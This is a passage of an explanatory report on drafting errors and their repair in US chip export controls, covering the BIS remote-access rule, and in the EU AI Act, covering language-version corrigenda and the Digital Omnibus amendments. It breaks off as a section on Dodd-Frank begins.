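The Semiconductor Industry Association sent BIS 28 pages of comments on the last day of the comment period. The association has an interest in looser controls, and much of the letter argues that the rules help foreign competitors. But several of its points concern only the wording of the rules, so readers can check them against the text.

In one case, the preamble again conflicted with the rule. BIS said in the preamble that it was narrowing a list of exempt equipment, and its new list left out a type of mask numbered 3B001.g, but the rule still exempted that type. The association also pointed out that BIS referred in its explanation to controlling "EUV masks", although the relevant entry covers only the blank plates.

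A new paragraph on indirect exports caused more difficulty. It required a licence when an American part went into foreign equipment that would then help a Chinese company make chipmaking machines. The third of its three conditions was that the "development" or "production" must be by a company headquartered in China or another listed country. The text did not make clear whether this meant the company making the foreign equipment, the company making the chipmaking machines, or both. The association described four supply chains and asked BIS which of them needed a licence.

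The association objected most strongly to a change that BIS had made outside the regulations, in its answers to earlier comments. BIS wrote that a manufacturer that "restructures its supply chain to avoid a license requirement" would still need a licence. The statute forbids *evading* the controls. The association argued that BIS had always treated this as a ban on deception, as in its 2017 case against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had used front companies and false statements to supply Iran. On that view, a firm may openly replace American parts with Japanese ones. The association asked BIS to withdraw the statements and, if it wanted a wider ban, to propose one with a definition and invite comments. This request seems reasonable, because the answers would affect every exporter, not just chip makers.

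Other questions had been open since the October rules. The association asked how an exporter should determine where a company is "headquartered", a term on which many of the controls depend. Akin Gump found no answer in the April rule, and no further explanation of "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". The association repeated comments from January 2024 that BIS had not addressed, and said it expected another corrections rule.

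The association's own letter contains the same kind of mistake. In one passage, the association asks for faster licensing for American companies and for those based in "Country Groups D:5 and D:6", but D:5 is the list of countries under an arms embargo. It evidently meant A:5 and A:6, the groups of allies and partners that it names elsewhere in the letter.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

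Akin Gump also observed that the April rule did not address cloud computing. Export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad. BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre.

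In 2009 it was reasonable to read "export" as excluding the rental of chips over a network. This became a serious gap once the chip rules tried to deny China computing power, because a customer gets the same power whether it owns the chips or rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a partial step in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which required buyers to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced the general control that November.

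The new rule regulates the supply of chips rather than contracts to rent computing power. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, the change of use can itself require a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, and rescinds an earlier worldwide licensing scheme.

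"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the training-compute threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

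The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked facilities are those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they provide 12.7 million. The combined figure counts if the sites are linked, and cloud companies routinely connect their sites for the purposes in the definition. Morrison Foerster names the limit and the method of adding sites together as key subjects for comments.

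Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies "significant but contestable". In Wiley's reading, US export controls did not bar such remote access before this rule. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably object if BIS now treated its earlier business as a breach.

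The timetable leaves little room for corrections. The rule took effect on publication, with a 30-day savings clause for some shipments already on their way. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must *obtain* a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will have 29 days after comments close to correct any error before that deadline. It had not publicly announced an FAQ or correction by early December 2026, when the rule was only about two weeks old.

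The rule may also be harder to correct because BIS will receive the questions about it, but people outside BIS know what the drafters meant. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Steady learning or failure to consult?

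On a favourable reading, BIS learned from each round. It removed the link condition that had let the A800 through, restored the controls that the .z paragraphs had weakened, and eventually covered rented chips. It also answered dozens of comments in its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment, and revised four of those answers in April 2024 after companies asked for clarification.

The less favourable reading is that exporters and their lawyers have repeatedly had to find mistakes in rules that already bound them. This happened even with the April 2024 rule, whose purpose was to correct errors. Akin Gump noticed the mismatch in the ACA exception before the comment period closed. If BIS had shown the draft to a few specialists for a week, they would probably have found it too.

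Prior consultation would have helped much less with the chip limits. Commenters could have warned BIS that a condition was easy to avoid, but they could not have pointed to the A800 or H20, because Nvidia designed those chips to fit limits BIS had already set. Publishing a proposal would also have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The government considered that danger serious enough to cancel the remaining weeks of Nvidia's grace period by letter in October 2023. Any numerical limit encourages companies to design products just below it, and revising the rule quickly is a reasonable way to deal with them.

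The case for secrecy does not cover errors such as a wrong unit, a reference to a missing note or a paragraph that decontrols powerful computers, because learning of these errors early would not have helped anyone stockpile chips. BIS could also have had specialists check the text without publishing it. It has technical advisory committees drawn partly from industry, and the Semiconductor Industry Association urged it to consult them on the definition of a data centre. The association also urged the Commerce Department to quickly appoint members to a presidential advisory subcommittee on export controls and to convene it by mid-2024.

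BIS had publicly stated its position on cloud computing in 2009, and lawyers were pointing out the consequences for AI by the spring of 2024. BIS had the information it needed, but it took more than two and a half years after that to issue a general control. The cloud gap therefore did not come from poor drafting or a lack of consultation.

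## What did the corrigenda to the EU AI Act change?

BIS's mistakes were in a single English text that every exporter read, but the EU AI Act has 24 official texts, one for each EU language, and they can differ in meaning. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the Council circulated four rounds of corrections to the translations, covering eleven languages and leaving the English unchanged. Most corrections were minor, but one restored a missing "not" to the German text of a definition on which one of the Act's bans depends.

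### How one negotiated text becomes 24

Biel and Pytel (2021), in *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures*, describe the English version of an EU law as a base text that negotiators keep rewriting. Translators often start from unfinished drafts and have to update their translations when the English changes. They cannot correct a mistake in the English, even an obvious one. Lawyer-linguists then check that the language versions agree.

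Once the Official Journal publishes the law, all the language versions are equally authentic, so a court in Munich treats the German text as the law itself, not as a translation.

The AI Act went from informal agreement to publication in seven months. According to European Sources Online, negotiators reached the agreement on 9 December 2023, the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Official Journal published it on 12 July.

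The Parliament voted before the lawyer-linguists had finished their work. On 16 April it published a corrigendum to the text it had approved, which DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) describes as correcting the language, numbering and references. Under Rule 241 of the rules of procedure in force at the time (European Parliament, 2023), the responsible committee checks a draft corrigendum and the Parliament then announces it in session. The corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group or enough members ask for a vote within 24 hours.

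This corrigendum was issued before the Act became law, so nobody had to obey the uncorrected text. Corrections after publication are more delicate because people may already have relied on the wrong version.

### How the Council corrects a published law

The Council of the European Union's procedure for correcting laws is based on a statement it made in 1975 and still cites on its correction notices. Baryń and Kowalski explain how it works. If an error got in after the presidents of the two institutions signed the law, for example during typesetting, the Council's lawyer-linguists only need the agreement of their counterparts in the Parliament. If the error was already there at signing, they also send the draft corrigendum to the member states, and it goes to the Official Journal if nobody objects in time. Ministers formally adopt it only if someone asks them to.

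The corrections to the AI Act all went to the member states, which had eight days to respond in three rounds and three days in the other. That is enough time to check whether a word is missing, but probably not enough for a government to ask companies whether any had acted on the old wording.

The Council labelled all these errors "obvious". Under its internal drafting manual, which Biel and Pytel quote, corrigenda are reserved for incomprehensible passages and errors "liable to produce undesired legal effects", and staff should leave unimportant typing errors alone. The AI Act notices do not follow that advice very closely, since one removes a doubled full stop from the Czech text.

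### The missing "not"

The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, such as images of their faces. The definition excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service *and* strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 gives the example of a filter that lets online shoppers see how a product would look on them.

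The German version omitted *nicht* ("not"), so its definition covered a system only if the system was ancillary and strictly necessary, the opposite of the English. The German definition therefore included the shopping filter but excluded software built to sort faces by religion.

The definition matters because Article 5 bans biometric categorisation systems that infer certain sensitive traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation. Read literally, the German text of the ban missed the products it was written for. It could apply only to the incidental features that legislators had meant to exempt, few of which infer traits such as religion. The error therefore made the ban both too narrow and too broad, but its narrowness was much more serious.

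The reversed definition stood for 454 days, from 12 July 2024 until 9 October 2025, when the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* restored the missing word. The ban had applied since 2 February 2025, according to EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, so it applied with the wrong definition for 249 days. For the last 68 of those days, a breach could lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

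The formal procedure accounts for very little of this delay. The Council of the European Union circulated its draft on 17 September 2025, 22 days before publication. The other 432 days cover the time before anyone noticed the error and any time between its discovery and the draft.

The corrected German sentence is still awkward because *nicht* now stands in the first half of the condition. A very literal reader could take the definition to cover only systems that are not ancillary but *are* strictly necessary. Software that sorts faces by religion is neither ancillary nor strictly necessary, so that reading would still exclude it. The purpose of the definition makes the right meaning clear, but *es sei denn* ("unless") would have avoided the problem.

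### What else changed in October 2025

The Council's September draft covered nine languages. Several of its other corrections also affected who had to do what.

- **German.** The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. In English this rule covers "operators", which includes the companies that supply AI systems as well as those that use them. The German text had *Betreiber*, its term for "deployers", the organisations that use a system. A supplier could have concluded that the rule did not protect its older products. The corrected text has *Akteure*, the German term for operators.
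- **Swedish.** A "provider" is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. In the English definition, eight words separate "has" from "developed", and the Swedish text treated "has" as meaning "possesses". A company that merely had a system and sold it under its own name would have counted as a provider. The practical effect was probably small, because another article makes companies that put their own name on a high-risk system responsible as providers anyway.
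- **Hungarian.** The term for "serious incident" meant "serious unexpected event". Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, and a provider could have argued that a failure it had predicted in its own risk assessment was not unexpected. The draft changed the term in eleven places and reprinted the whole article on reporting.
- **Slovenian.** Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for designing the system and for checking the design. The Slovenian text instead referred to development and quality assurance, which the English text covers in the next point. The duty concerning design was therefore missing.

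The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* changed the Spanish text's word for a deepfake from *ultrasuplantación*, roughly "ultra-impersonation", to *ultrafalsificación*, "ultra-forgery". The new term is better because the definition also covers fake objects, places and events, which cannot be impersonated. The definition itself stayed the same, so the change did not affect which images people must disclose as artificial. The corrected sentence in Article 50 still contains a typing error, with the word *para* ("for") appearing twice in a row.

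The corrections to Article 51(2) are hard to see. This provision sets the Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission can change by delegated act. In plain-text copies of the Council's draft, the old and new sentences are identical in both Slovak and Swedish, and all of them contain "1025". In the Irish text, "10^25" becomes "1025".

The corrections probably concern typography. The Slovak and Swedish versions had probably printed the 25 on the same line as the 10, and the Irish version had used a caret, where all three needed a raised exponent. Taken literally, the Slovak and Swedish thresholds would then have been 1,025 operations, which every general-purpose model would have exceeded. Such an absurdly low number is unlikely to have misled anyone, but plain text drops superscripts, so a person or program working from it will still find "1025" after the correction.

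### The later rounds

| Languages | Council draft | Time to object | Most serious correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Spanish, French, Irish, Lithuanian, Hungarian, Slovak, Slovenian, Swedish | 17 September 2025 | 8 days | German: restored "not" in the definition of a biometric categorisation system |
| Dutch, Slovenian | 12 December 2025 | 3 days | Slovenian: definition of a general-purpose AI model |
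| Czech | 16 March 2026 | 8 days | Duty to keep logs moved from "users" to providers |
| Spanish, Dutch | 17 April 2026 | 8 days | Dutch: two paragraphs of the article on serious incidents both had the number 11 |

The Dutch text had also lost a "not", but in a recital, which is not legally binding. Recital 19 explains which places count as publicly accessible, which matters for the limits on police use of live facial recognition. The Dutch version counted online spaces as publicly accessible "because they are not physical spaces". Readers could tell that something was wrong because the reason contradicted the rule, whereas nothing within the sentence revealed the error in the German definition.

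The Slovenian text needed a second round of corrections less than three months after the first. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model required "significant general usefulness" where the English has "significant generality". A model can be useful to many people while doing only one thing, so the Slovenian wording could have covered the wrong models, although the definition also requires the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The Council of the European Union's December draft replaced the Slovenian term for "high-impact capabilities" in recital 111, but mistakenly kept the old term in a corrected sentence from the same recital four items later.

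Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, but the Czech text mistakenly put this duty on "users". The Commission's original 2021 proposal used that word for what the final Act calls deployers, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The Council of the European Union proposed the correction before the duty had begun to apply, which makes this correction much less troublesome than the German one.

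The last round of corrections was almost entirely clerical. The Council of the European Union fixed the Dutch numbering and removed two stray letters from a Spanish list of EU databases. The Official Journal of the European Union published the Spanish corrections as *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026) on 4 May 2026, 17 days after the draft.

### Is the AI Act unusual?

Like the AI Act, other EU regulations have needed corrigenda. Biel and Pytel counted those issued for the Polish versions of regulations adopted jointly by the Parliament and the Council. They found 38 in 2016, or about one for every five of the 182 such regulations passed from 2014 to 2016. The Commission aims to keep the rate below 0.5% for translations of its own acts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because laws that go through the Parliament and the Council change more often before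 adoption and attract more readers afterwards.

Biel and Pytel also found that most of the translation errors corrected in 2016 came from a batch of regulations, over 600 pages long, that the Official Journal had published on a single day in December 2013. Typing errors made up 31% of the corrections in 2016 but only 6% in 2017. They conclude that the translators must have worked under extreme time pressure. This is plausible, but they infer the pressure partly from the errors, so they cannot also use it to prove that pressure caused the errors.

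The absence of English corrections is more surprising, because 32 of the 82 Polish corrigenda from 2015 to 2017 dealt only with mistakes that translators had copied from the English. The English text of the AI Act may have had unusually few errors. Officials may also have saved corrections for the amending law, which made some technical corrections when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

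### How much may a corrigendum change?

A corrigendum is supposed to bring the published text back to what the legislature decided. The EU treaties do not list it as a type of legal act, and it has no preamble, signature or starting date of its own. According to Baryń and Kowalski, it replaces the faulty words as if the law had always contained the right ones.

For this reason, Michal Bobek, a legal scholar who later became an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, objected to how the institutions used corrigenda. Biel and Pytel report that Bobek (2009) separated formal corrections, such as a missing letter, from those that change a rule's meaning, such as turning a positive sentence into a negative one, which is what happened to the German definition. He argued that changes of the second kind are amendments in substance, and that the institutions were using corrigenda too freely to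 repair translations they should have checked earlier.

The Commission is stricter about correcting its own acts. On 3 October 2025, six days before the German correction, the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published a Commission regulation correcting an error in the Swedish version of a rule on small farm subsidies. The Commission used a new legal act because the error affected the content of the provision. The European Commission also drew up a delegated regulation to correct a faulty definition in 14 language versions of a banking rule. This practice suggests that if the Commission alone had adopted the AI Act, correcting the missing "not" would also have required a new legal act.

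Parliament and Council have made corrections that changed a law's meaning before. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, originally required certain organisations to appoint a data protection officer if their core activities involved large-scale processing of sensitive data *and* criminal records. A corrigendum changed "and" to "or", so either kind of data was enough. It appeared on 23 May 2018, two days before the law began to apply, so organisations had little time to prepare, but nobody had yet broken the rule.

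Baryń and Kowalski recommend that the two institutions consider using a full correcting act for errors of substance. Its preamble would explain what had gone wrong, and it would normally apply only to the future. The disadvantage is that a correcting act is slower because it has to go through the legislative procedure, while the German corrigendum took 22 days from draft to publication. Leaving the reversed text in place for several more months would have been hard to justify with a ban already in force.

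### Was the German change a correction?

The legislature's intention is clear, because the other language versions did not need this correction and it makes no sense to ban intrusive software only when it is an incidental and technically necessary part of something else. EU courts would probably have reached the same result without the corrigendum. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing its language versions, and when they diverge, the Court looks to the purpose of the rule. On this approach, the German sentence never had a separate meaning, and the corrigendum only made the printed text match the law.

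The correction looks different to someone who had only the German text. A shop with a virtual fitting filter is not harmed, because the correction takes its product out of the definition. But suppose a German company started selling software in March 2025 that guesses people's religion from their faces, after its lawyer read the definition and concluded that the product fell outside it. If the corrigendum applies from the beginning, the company broke the law from its first sale.

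That company would not deserve much sympathy, since a careful lawyer should have noticed that the definition defeated the purpose of the ban. Readers of the Romanian state-aid rule in the *On Air Media* case had a better excuse, because nothing in their version looked wrong. Still, a duty to compare 24 language versions is easier to impose on a court than on a small business, and Bobek points out that EU law does not explicitly say whether corrigenda apply retroactively. Courts can reasonably treat the restored "not" as a correction when deciding what the ban means. Using it to fine someone for sales made before 9 October 2025 would be much harder to defend, because the ban did not cover their product under the official German text at the time.

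## Why did the EU AI Act also need an amending law?

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. A corrigendum can only restore what Parliament and Council decided, and they had chosen that date, so changing it required an amending law.

The Commission proposed an amending law on 19 November 2025 (Pingen, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, 2026). The proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the Official Journal published the law on 24 July.

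EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication. For the Omnibus, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to apply. The legislators shortened the wait to three days, so the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The process took 250 days, compared with 22 for the German corrigendum.

Some changes in the Omnibus correct mistakes, others clarify wording or move dates, and several introduce new policy. Parliament and Council used the term "technical correction" for only two of the changes.

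### The two technical corrections

One of these concerns AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. Article 43(3) sets out how assessors check AI systems in these products. The old text, which the European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces, listed the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation but left out those on quality management. As a result, the provider of an AI system for a medical scanner had to run a quality management system that the assessment did not cover.

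The new text requires an assessment of the quality management system and adds the missing points of Annex VII. The European Commission had proposed a vaguer version that would have applied Annex VII as a whole, but Parliament and Council named the individual points.

Parliament and Council had used a corrigendum to fix a similar reference in the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 43(3) of the AI Act was less suitable for one. The old paragraph did not look wrong on its own, and the fix adds a check that manufacturers will have to go through. An amending law avoided any argument about whether the error was obvious enough for a corrigendum.

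The other technical correction filled a gap in the AI Act's coverage of civil aviation. The Act had amended the EU's aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. But the Commission writes such rules under many articles of that regulation, and the Act had added this requirement to only some of them. The Omnibus adds it to seven more. The correction imposes nothing on airlines or manufacturers until the Commission makes new rules.

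### What counts as a safety component?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. The second is to be a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. Which systems are high-risk in the second way therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "safety component".

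The old definition of "safety component", reprinted in Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, covered a component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property. It did not define "safety function". The European Parliament and Council concluded that providers could not tell whether their systems qualified, and that the definition could classify too many systems as high-risk.

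Suppose a manufacturer adds an AI module to a lift. The module predicts where people will call the lift and sends empty cars to those floors. A separate controller that doesn't use AI prevents any car from moving with its doors open. If the AI module fails, people wait longer for a lift.

A cautious lawyer might have said under the old wording that anything directing a lift's movement has a safety function. Now a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, service efficiency and similar purposes. The module is therefore not a safety component.

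The result changes if the manufacturer removes the separate controller and a fault in the AI could move a car while someone is stepping out. The module is then a safety component under both versions, whatever its maker intended, because its failure would endanger people. An AI camera that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is also a safety component under both versions.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) correctly describes the definition as narrower, but notes that it still covers components whose failure would endanger people. The change mainly helps makers of harmless components that might have been covered under a broad reading of "safety function". It is a reasonable fix for possible over-coverage, although the original definition was more unclear than plainly wrong. The Commission had not proposed the change.

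Under a related change, an AI component no longer becomes high-risk because its product needs an independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible interference with radio signals.

Recital 7 does not quite match the new Article 6, which it explains. The article excludes only "non-safety related aspects" of automation and the other listed purposes. In the recital, those words apply only to quality control, so a literal reader could take the exclusion to cover an automatic emergency brake. Only the article is binding, so the brake remains a safety component.

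### When is a system already on the market?

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before its requirements for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The original text did not make clear whether this exemption covered individual units or whole models. If a manufacturer sells one AI door camera for lifts the day before the deadline and 10,000 identical cameras afterwards, the exemption could cover only the first camera or all of them.

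EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so the 10,000 later cameras would fall under the new duties. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, however, one unit lawfully sold or put into service before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

This gives companies a clear answer, but it also gives them a reason to sell a single unit just before the deadline, because they can then sell unchanged copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

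The one-unit rule also appears only in the recital. The binding text, Article 111(2), still refers to "high-risk AI systems" that have been placed on the market, so a court would have to use the recital to reach the intended result. The article also refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter has more than one. Most readers will use the date for their own kind of system. That is clearly the sensible reading, but Parliament and Council could have stated it in the article.

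### Deadlines that depended on missing standards

The Omnibus postponed the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI systems in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers set the original dates expecting other bodies to finish their work in time. The Act sets broad requirements, for example on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into harmonised standards, with specific methods and tests. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

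Without standards, some companies would also have faced a different procedure. Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system that has applied harmonised standards can choose to assess the system itself. If no such standards or equivalent Commission specifications exist, it must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. The lack of standards would therefore have sent more providers to notified bodies, but member states were also late in designating authorities and assessors.

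Legislators had made a poor forecast and written it into the law as a fixed date. This was not a drafting error, because the text matched what they intended.

The European Commission proposed a more flexible timetable. Once it decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available, the duties would begin six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems. They would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. For example, if the Commission had made that decision on 1 March 2027, the duties for hiring software, an Annex III system, would have started on 1 September 2027.

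Parliament and Council replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, set at the latest the mechanism would have allowed. Companies now know when to be ready, and the Commission cannot influence the start date by deciding what counts as adequate support. But the duties cannot begin sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice between enforcing the duties without them and passing another amending law.

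### Why guidance was not enough

The Commission had tried to help companies without changing the law. It ran a help desk and published guidelines. Its November 2025 proposal listed twelve more sets in preparation, on subjects such as the classification of high-risk systems, the reporting of serious incidents and the meaning of a substantial modification.

Some of this guidance was late. Article 73 of the AI Act required guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission still listed it as in preparation more than three months later. The deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification was 2 February 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave delayed guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

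The Act had also required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plans that providers use to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission asked the legislators to drop this requirement. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Timely guidance could have solved only part of the problem. The Commission could have explained how it interpreted "safety function", and many companies would probably have followed that interpretation, although a court could have rejected it. But guidance could not add the missing quality management check to Article 43(3) or change a date in the Act. Even a Commission promise not to enforce the high-risk duties would have had limited value, because national authorities were responsible for most enforcement and the Commission could not make that promise for them.

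### New policy in the same law

The clearest new policy is a ban on AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus set both bans to start on 2 December 2026.

A provider breaches the bans if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A deployer breaches them only by using a system to produce it. So a company that sells a photo editor with no safeguards against "nudifying" people could break the law, but a shop that uses the same editor to change the background of a product photo would not.

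These bans were not in the Commission's proposal. Spain suggested a new ban during the negotiations. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the Omnibus, and said it would watch for the Council lawyers' analysis of whether to include it. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that they were responding to developments since the AI Act's adoption. They also justified the bans as "addressing implementation challenges", which stretches the term a good deal.

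The Omnibus weakened the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure sufficient literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

The law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, if a company makes both a language model and a chatbot based on it, the AI Office supervises the chatbot. National authorities normally remain responsible for systems built on another company's model, such as one made by a hospital supplier.

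The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, order companies to keep documents and impose fines. The Commission had wanted to define many of these powers itself in later implementing acts. Parliament and Council instead wrote them into the Omnibus, along with companies' right to see the case against them. This let the public and the companies concerned see the powers more fully before they took effect.

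### Simplification or less protection?

The Commission described its proposal as "technical in nature". It argued that the changes would make agreed rules work better and estimated that they would save €297 million to €433 million. It had received 513 responses to its call for evidence on the wider package of digital laws, and reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, reported that all three EU institutions presented the final law as simplification without deregulation.

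The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the amending law's aim but objected to several of its means (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPB brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they warned that simplification must not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

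The data protection authorities objected most strongly to the Commission's proposal to drop a registration requirement. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system belongs to one of the categories in Annex III, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The original Act required the provider to list that system in a public register anyway. The authorities argued that dropping this requirement would encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve, because the public would no longer see the claims.

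| Subject | Commission's proposal | Position of the EDPB and EDPS | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | No longer required | Keep the duty | Duty kept, with less information required |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states encourage companies to act | Keep a duty on companies | Companies have a weaker duty |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system | Allowed where necessary and proportionate, with safeguards | Allow only where the possible harm is serious enough | Allowed where strictly necessary, for biases likely to harm health, safety or rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination |
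| High-risk duties | Start depends on standards and other support, with final dates | Keep delays as short as possible | Start on the final dates |
| Marking AI-generated content from systems already on sale | Six extra months | Consider keeping the original date for transparency duties | Four extra months |

Parliament and Council moved towards the data protection authorities' position on most of these points, but not on the high-risk dates. Their compromise on registration also undermines the Commission's reason for not carrying out an impact assessment, which was that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. The legislators found an option between keeping the full registration duty and abolishing it, and the Commission could have compared all three.

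The critics therefore had good reason to object to the label "technical". It fit the repairs to Article 43(3) and the aviation regulation, but not the removal of a public register entry or of a company's duty to train its staff. The Commission had also said its changes would not affect which AI systems the Act regulated. That may have been true of the proposal, but it is not true of the final law, which changed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own safety regulation.

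The postponement reduced protection too, at least for a time. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the high-risk duties would have provided under the original timetable. Because of the one-unit rule, some applicants may lack it for much longer. There was still a case for the delay, since duties that companies do not know how to meet and authorities are not ready to enforce may protect people less than they appear to. Whether that justifies the delay is a policy question, even if the change is described as technical.

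The procedure was still much more open than a corrigendum, because critics could read the proposal and persuade legislators to change it. But the deadline put pressure on the debate. Anyone who wanted more time to discuss the literacy duty or the AI Office's powers risked letting the high-risk duties start before the law was ready. A short law that changed only the dates would have removed that pressure, and the other changes could have followed separately.

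### Mistakes in the amending law

The haste may also explain some slips in the published English text. In recital 7, a point beginning "First" has no second point after it. Under the new Article 75(2a), national authorities must help the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but paragraph 1a is about reporting serious incidents. The duty to help is in paragraph 1b.

The ambiguity in the limit on daily penalties is potentially more serious. For each day of delay, the limit is 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year. If "average daily" applies to both income and turnover, the limit for a company with an annual turnover of €73 billion would be €10 million a day. If it applies only to income, the limit could be 5% of annual turnover, or €3.65 billion, a day. Legislators almost certainly meant the first, and penalties must in any case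 be proportionate, but the wording should rule out the second.

Readers have also had some trouble keeping up with the amended law. Orrick's summary gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the Commission's delegated act on overlaps between the AI Act and product laws, but the date in the Omnibus is 2 August 2027. The European Commission left the old Article 43 on its information site after the change, under a notice that the text was out of date. The law firm Osborne Clarke had a marked-up version of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ready three days after the Omnibus entered into force.

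## What does financial regulation show about repairing large rulebooks?

US financial law has a longer record of repairs than the AI Act. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The act reorganised bank supervision, created a consumer protection agency and brought most of the derivatives market under regulation. Legislators and agencies were still correcting the act and the rules made under it ten years later.

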